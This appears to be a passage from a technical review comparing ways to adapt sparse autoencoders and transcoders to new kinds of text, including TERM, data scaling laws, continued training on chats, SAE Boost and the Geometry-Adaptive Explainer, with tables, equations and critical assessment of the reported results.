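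The evidence from classifiers is mixed too. Classifiers trained on SAE reconstructions did best in 12 of 18 comparisons when the SAE was trained on the model's own text, although one of those wins was by 0.0001. On a sentiment task with Gemma 2B, the SAE trained on the model's own text trailed the best web-trained SAE by nearly 7 percentage points. SAEs trained on the model's own text had more consistent reconstruction across datasets than those trained on FineWeb, but SAEs trained on The Pile did about as well.

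Generated text may not help much with a specific shift. A model that starts from an empty document will probably write few chemistry papers or jailbreak prompts, so its SAE will be trained on few of them. Generated text seems most useful when the model handles the alternative text badly, or when there is no suitable text to collect.

### Giving rare inputs more weight

Ordinary training averages the error over all tokens, so rare inputs have little influence. Tilted empirical risk minimisation (TERM) gives more weight to inputs with large errors. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on input $i$, TERM minimises

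$$\frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\ell_i}\right)$$

where a larger $t$ gives more weight to the worst cases. Suppose 99 tokens have a loss of 1 and one token has a loss of 5. In an ordinary average, the unusual token gets 1% of the weight in the gradient. With $t = 1$, it gets $e^5/(99e + e^5)$, or about 36%.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith used tilted empirical risk minimization (TERM) to train SAEs for rare concepts. Lim and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in 12 tests, covering two models, three kinds of new text, and both SAEs and transcoders. TERM raised comprehensiveness, the ablation score, in 5 tests and lowered it in 7. It brought the change in the model's loss closer to zero in only 7.

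This is weak evidence against the original method, because Lim and colleagues applied TERM only to the original training text. Extra weight can't help with a concept that never appears in that text. TERM may also give extra weight to the wrong tokens, since a large error can come from a massive activation as well as from a rare concept. Both problems should be smaller if the training text comes from the domain of interest.

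### How much text is enough?

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, asked how many different activations an SAE needs if it can see each one many times. They trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with up to 1.28 billion activations in total, drawn from stored sets of various sizes. If a set of $U$ activations supplies $N$ training examples, each activation gets $R = N/U - 1$ repeats. The number of fresh activations that would be equally useful is

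$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

where $R^*$ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Explained variance then follows

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A D^{-\alpha} - B N_{\mathrm{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the number of latents and the other letters are fitted constants. With the fitted values, $R^*$ is about 24 for 16,000 latents and 12 for 64,000, so larger dictionaries benefit less from repetition. For the smaller dictionary, 20 million activations used 64 times each are worth about 465 million fresh ones.

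In practice, those 20 million were enough to bring the explained variance within 0.005 of the best result. Each doubling of the dictionary doubled the number needed, up to 160 million for 128,000 latents. With 32,000 latents and half the training budget, mathematical text needed 80 million and Python code needed 40 million. Each result comes from a single training run. The tests used new text from the same source as the training text, so they don't show how well an SAE works when its inputs change.

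The law is also little help with rare features. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a 14% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million, if tokens are independent. Repeating the set 64 times doesn't change that, whereas 1.28 billion fresh activations would include about 128 examples. Missing such a feature hardly affects explained variance on ordinary text, but it could matter a lot if the feature becomes common in new text.

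*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs need much less data to reconstruct well than to learn stable latents. It compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million. Even those trained on 5 million had nearly the same loss recovered as those trained on 500 million. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same latent in the 500-million-token run, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million.

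Even these figures may be too high. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs from different seeds would probably agree less. The paper also doesn't compare two SAEs that were each trained on 500 million tokens, so we don't know how high the share could be.

Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as far apart as possible instead of at random. This raised automated interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but made the model's loss worse. With 5 million tokens, the chosen activations had norms 29% larger on average than typical ones. Training on unusual activations might help an SAE with unusual inputs, but Ghosh and colleagues did not test this.

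### Continuing to train on chats

An existing SAE can also continue training on the new kind of text. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) did this for five layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, training Gemma Scope SAEs further on a large collection of chatbot conversations. Google had originally trained these SAEs on the base model, which has not learned to chat or to refuse requests, so both the text and the model differed from those used in the original training.

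The test used the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The direction computed from the SAE's reconstructions had a cosine similarity to the original of 0.86 before the extra training and 0.98 afterwards.

In Yeo and colleagues' tests on the model's own answers to ordinary instructions, retraining the SAEs cut the loss they added by at least 74% in every layer. The loss without an SAE was 0.299. The original SAEs raised it by 0.125–0.179, and the retrained ones by only 0.022–0.036. Yeo and colleagues call the improvement slight, but it seems larger than that. It is hard to see in loss recovered, which rose only from 0.98–0.99 to 1.00.

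The improvement may not come entirely from the chat text. The loss also fell in four of the five layers on The Pile, which contains mostly ordinary documents. The SAEs may have benefited from training on the chat model's activations, whatever the text, or from more training of any kind. Continuing to train a copy of the SAEs on the same chat model's activations, but with ordinary text, would help separate these explanations.

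A well-preserved refusal direction also doesn't show that any single latent represents refusal, because many latents could each contribute a small part of it. Yeo and colleagues found their refusal latents with the original SAEs and left the retrained SAEs for future work.

### Training a second SAE on the first one's errors

Longer training on narrower text can make an SAE forget. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, propose leaving the original SAE unchanged and training a small second one on its errors. The second SAE reads the same activation $x$ but learns to predict $e = x - \hat{x}$, using only text from the new domain. Its prediction $\hat{e}$ is then added to the original reconstruction:

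$$x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE has no decoder bias, so it contributes nothing when none of its latents are active. In the experiments, it had 1,024 latents, with about five active on each token during training. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5-7B SAE that was originally trained on educational web pages, after each method used 1 billion tokens of Russian text.

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, Russian | L0 on Russian |
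|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.719 | 0.455 | 57 |
| SAE Boost | 0.719 | 0.725 | 62 |
| 1,024 latents added to the original SAE | 0.708 | 0.741 | 71 |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0.517 | 0.829 | 50 |

SAE Boost also lowered the model's loss on Russian text with the SAE inserted, from 4.716 to 2.060. The loss fell by less on chemistry text and United Nations debates. Full fine-tuning gave the best reconstructions of the new text in all three domains, so it makes sense if the SAE is needed only for the new domain, but SAE Boost is better if the same SAE also has to work on general text. Second SAEs for three different domains could run together with little loss of accuracy.

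The second SAE needs a lot of training. When trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, it could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31%, presumably because its latents activated on text outside their domain.

Koriagin and colleagues argue that the new latents represent new concepts, partly because their directions are unlike those in the original dictionary. This is weak evidence, because the second SAE learns from the error that remains after the original SAE has captured all it can. For example, suppose a chemistry feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the original SAE has a latent along (1, 0) that captures the first coordinate. The error and the new latent then both point along (0, 1). The new latent looks new because it is orthogonal to the original one, but its cosine similarity to the feature is only 0.8, and removing it leaves the feature's first coordinate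 in place.

The new latents scored higher than the original ones on automated interpretability, averaging 0.75 versus 0.67 on one measure. But the new latents were scored on chemistry text and the original ones on general web pages, where their meanings may be harder to describe.

### Adjusting only the decoder

Lim and colleagues' Geometry-Adaptive Explainer (GAE) calculates a new decoder directly instead of training one, and leaves the language model and encoder unchanged. It needs activations from about 2,000 unlabeled prompts from the new text. The method builds on their geometric account, in which the high-energy directions of the activations move away from the directions that the dictionary covers best.

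**Rotation.** GAE finds the $r$ directions with the most energy in the new activations. It keeps the part of the dictionary that lies in its own $r$ main directions and rotates that part onto the new ones. Many rotations would do this, so it chooses the one that changes the dictionary least. If $W$ is the old dictionary, and the columns of $U_{\mathrm{dict}}$ and $U_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the two sets of directions, the result is

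$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\mathrm{new}}\, T\, U_{\mathrm{dict}}^\top W$$

where $T$ is the chosen rotation.

**Refitting.** The rotated dictionary points into the right space but may still reconstruct activations badly. GAE therefore fits a new dictionary $W'$ and bias $b$ to the codes $z_i$ that the unchanged encoder produces:

$$\min_{W',\,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert x_i - W' z_i - b \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert (I - \Pi_{\mathrm{new}})\,W' \rVert_F^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W' - \widetilde{W} \rVert_F^2$$

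Here $\Pi_{\mathrm{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new high-energy directions. The $\lambda_1$ penalty discourages dictionary directions from leaving that space, and the $\lambda_2$ penalty keeps them close to the rotated dictionary. The problem is a form of ridge regression, so it has an exact solution.

For example, suppose an SAE has one latent, with (1, 0) as both its encoder and dictionary direction. Activations on the new text lie on a line 30 degrees away, and one of them is (1.73, 1). The encoder outputs the first coordinate, 1.73. Rotating the dictionary direction onto the new line gives (0.87, 0.5), so the reconstruction is 1.73 × (0.87, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.87), which has the same direction as the activation but is too short. Refitting the dictionary direction without penalties gives (1, 0.58), and the reconstruction is then (1.73, 1), which matches the activation.

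The calculation takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and about 30 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, excluding the search for good settings. Fine-tuning the Llama SAE took almost five and a half hours.

### How the methods compare

The table shows Lim and colleagues' results for transcoders on prompts designed to induce hallucinations, which they treat as an adversarial shift.

| Method | GPT-2: comprehensiveness | GPT-2: change in loss | Pythia-1.4B: comprehensiveness | Pythia-1.4B: change in loss |
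|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.737 | 0.047 | 1.021 | 0.035 |
| TERM | 0.732 | 0.052 | 1.104 | 0.035 |
| Fine-tuned on new text | 0.579 | 0.011 | 1.502 | 0.028 |
| Retrained on new text | 0.528 | 0.276 | 1.393 | 0.031 |
| FaithfulSAE | 0.740 | 0.059 | 1.171 | 0.031 |
| SAE Boost | 0.921 | 0.021 | 1.530 | 0.028 |
| GAE | 0.963 | 0.001 | 1.693 | 0.028 |

GAE had the highest comprehensiveness in 11 of 12 comparisons across both models, all three kinds of text, and both SAEs and transcoders. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 1.885 against 1.880 for fine-tuning. SAE Boost came second on all three kinds of text for GPT-2 transcoders, but for GPT-2 SAEs it scored below the unadapted SAE on two of the three.

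Retraining did surprisingly badly on GPT-2 with these prompts, raising the change in loss almost sixfold. It used 100 million tokens. If the benchmark supplied far less unique text than that, the transcoder may have been trained on the same text too many times, which the scaling law suggests would hurt. On financial filings, retraining reduced the change in loss from 0.020 to 0.002.

Lim and colleagues also tuned GAE's settings separately for each model and kind of text, while monitoring comprehensiveness and the change in loss on held-out prompts from the same source. The best value of $r$ ranged from 4 to 1,024. For GPT-2 SAEs, they skipped the refit and used only the rotation. This tuning is legitimate, but it favours GAE over methods that were not tuned the same way.

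The change in loss also varies irregularly with the number of activations used for GAE. For the GPT-2 transcoder in the table, it was 0.001 with 2,048 activations, 0.012 with 4,096, and 0.002 with 8,192. The near-perfect figure in the table may therefore be partly luck.

Some of the improvement doesn't depend on a shift in the inputs. Lim and colleagues also applied GAE to held-out text from the collections they had trained the transcoders on, and comprehensiveness still rose from 1.011 to 1.109 for GPT-2 and from 0.746 to 0.820 for Pythia. They suggest that any small sample has its own geometry, which GAE can match. Alternatively, the refit may raise the score whether or not it repairs anything.

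The gain almost disappears on a larger model. For a public SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, GAE raised comprehensiveness from 0.789 to 0.794, while fine-tuning reached 0.791 and SAE Boost 0.790. The change in loss fell from 0.065 to 0.060. GAE was still the best of the four, but these differences are too small to support a ranking without repeated runs.

The results also suggest that the subspace gap is a poor target. Closing the gap by rotation alone lowered comprehensiveness for the GPT-2 transcoder, whereas rotation and the refit together left a gap of 1.59 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.96. One likely reason is that rotation alone squeezed all 24,576 dictionary directions into $r = 32$ of the 768 available dimensions, so latents with different effects had to overlap heavily. The refit lets them spread out again, and on its own it gave about half of the total improvement.

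### Does a latent keep its meaning?

GAE does not change the encoder, so each latent activates on the same text as before, at the same strength. A label based on that text still predicts when the latent will be active, but it may no longer describe what the latent does, because that depends on the latent's dictionary direction. Automated interpretability scores would not reflect such a change.

Lim and colleagues acknowledged this and tested nine latents in the GPT-2 transcoder, three each for nationalities, first names and professions. They selected the latents on ordinary text before any adaptation, then measured their direct effects on relevant tokens in new prompts. After GAE, the effects kept the same sign in 93–96% of cases, and their correlation with the original effects was 0.86–0.93. The average effect grew slightly, for example from 1.31 to 1.39 for nationalities.

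This is a fairer test than the earlier "American" example, for which Lim and colleagues chose the three latents with the largest effects under GAE, which makes the adapted transcoder look better. The nine latents suggest that latents mostly keep their meanings, but they are a tiny part of the dictionary, and all represent concepts with obvious output tokens.

There is also reason to expect refitting to change what some latents mean. The language model's weights are the same on the new text, so its direction for a concept may well stay the same, even if other directions now carry more energy. Suppose a latent correctly represents plural subjects with the direction (1, 0), and the SAE has no latent for financial terms, which lie along (0, 1). In the new filings, every plural subject is a financial term with a strength of 0.8, and no singular subject is. A refit without penalties changes the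 plural latent's direction to (1, 0.8), because this reconstructs the activations better.

The latent still activates on plural subjects, but removing it now also removes the financial information. If the model uses that information to predict the next word, the ablation does more damage and comprehensiveness can rise. A researcher might then conclude that the model relies on plurality when it relies on the financial term. Hedging mixes features in the same way, and the higher score would hide this mixing.

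Fine-tuning the whole SAE carries a similar risk and can also change when latents activate, so old labels need rechecking. SAE Boost avoids both problems for the original latents, so it is safer when people already depend on the existing labels.

Researchers could test whether a latent's moved direction is an improvement by subtracting the old direction from the original model's activations on new text, then doing the same with the new direction. Subtracting the better direction should affect the labelled concept more and unrelated concepts less.
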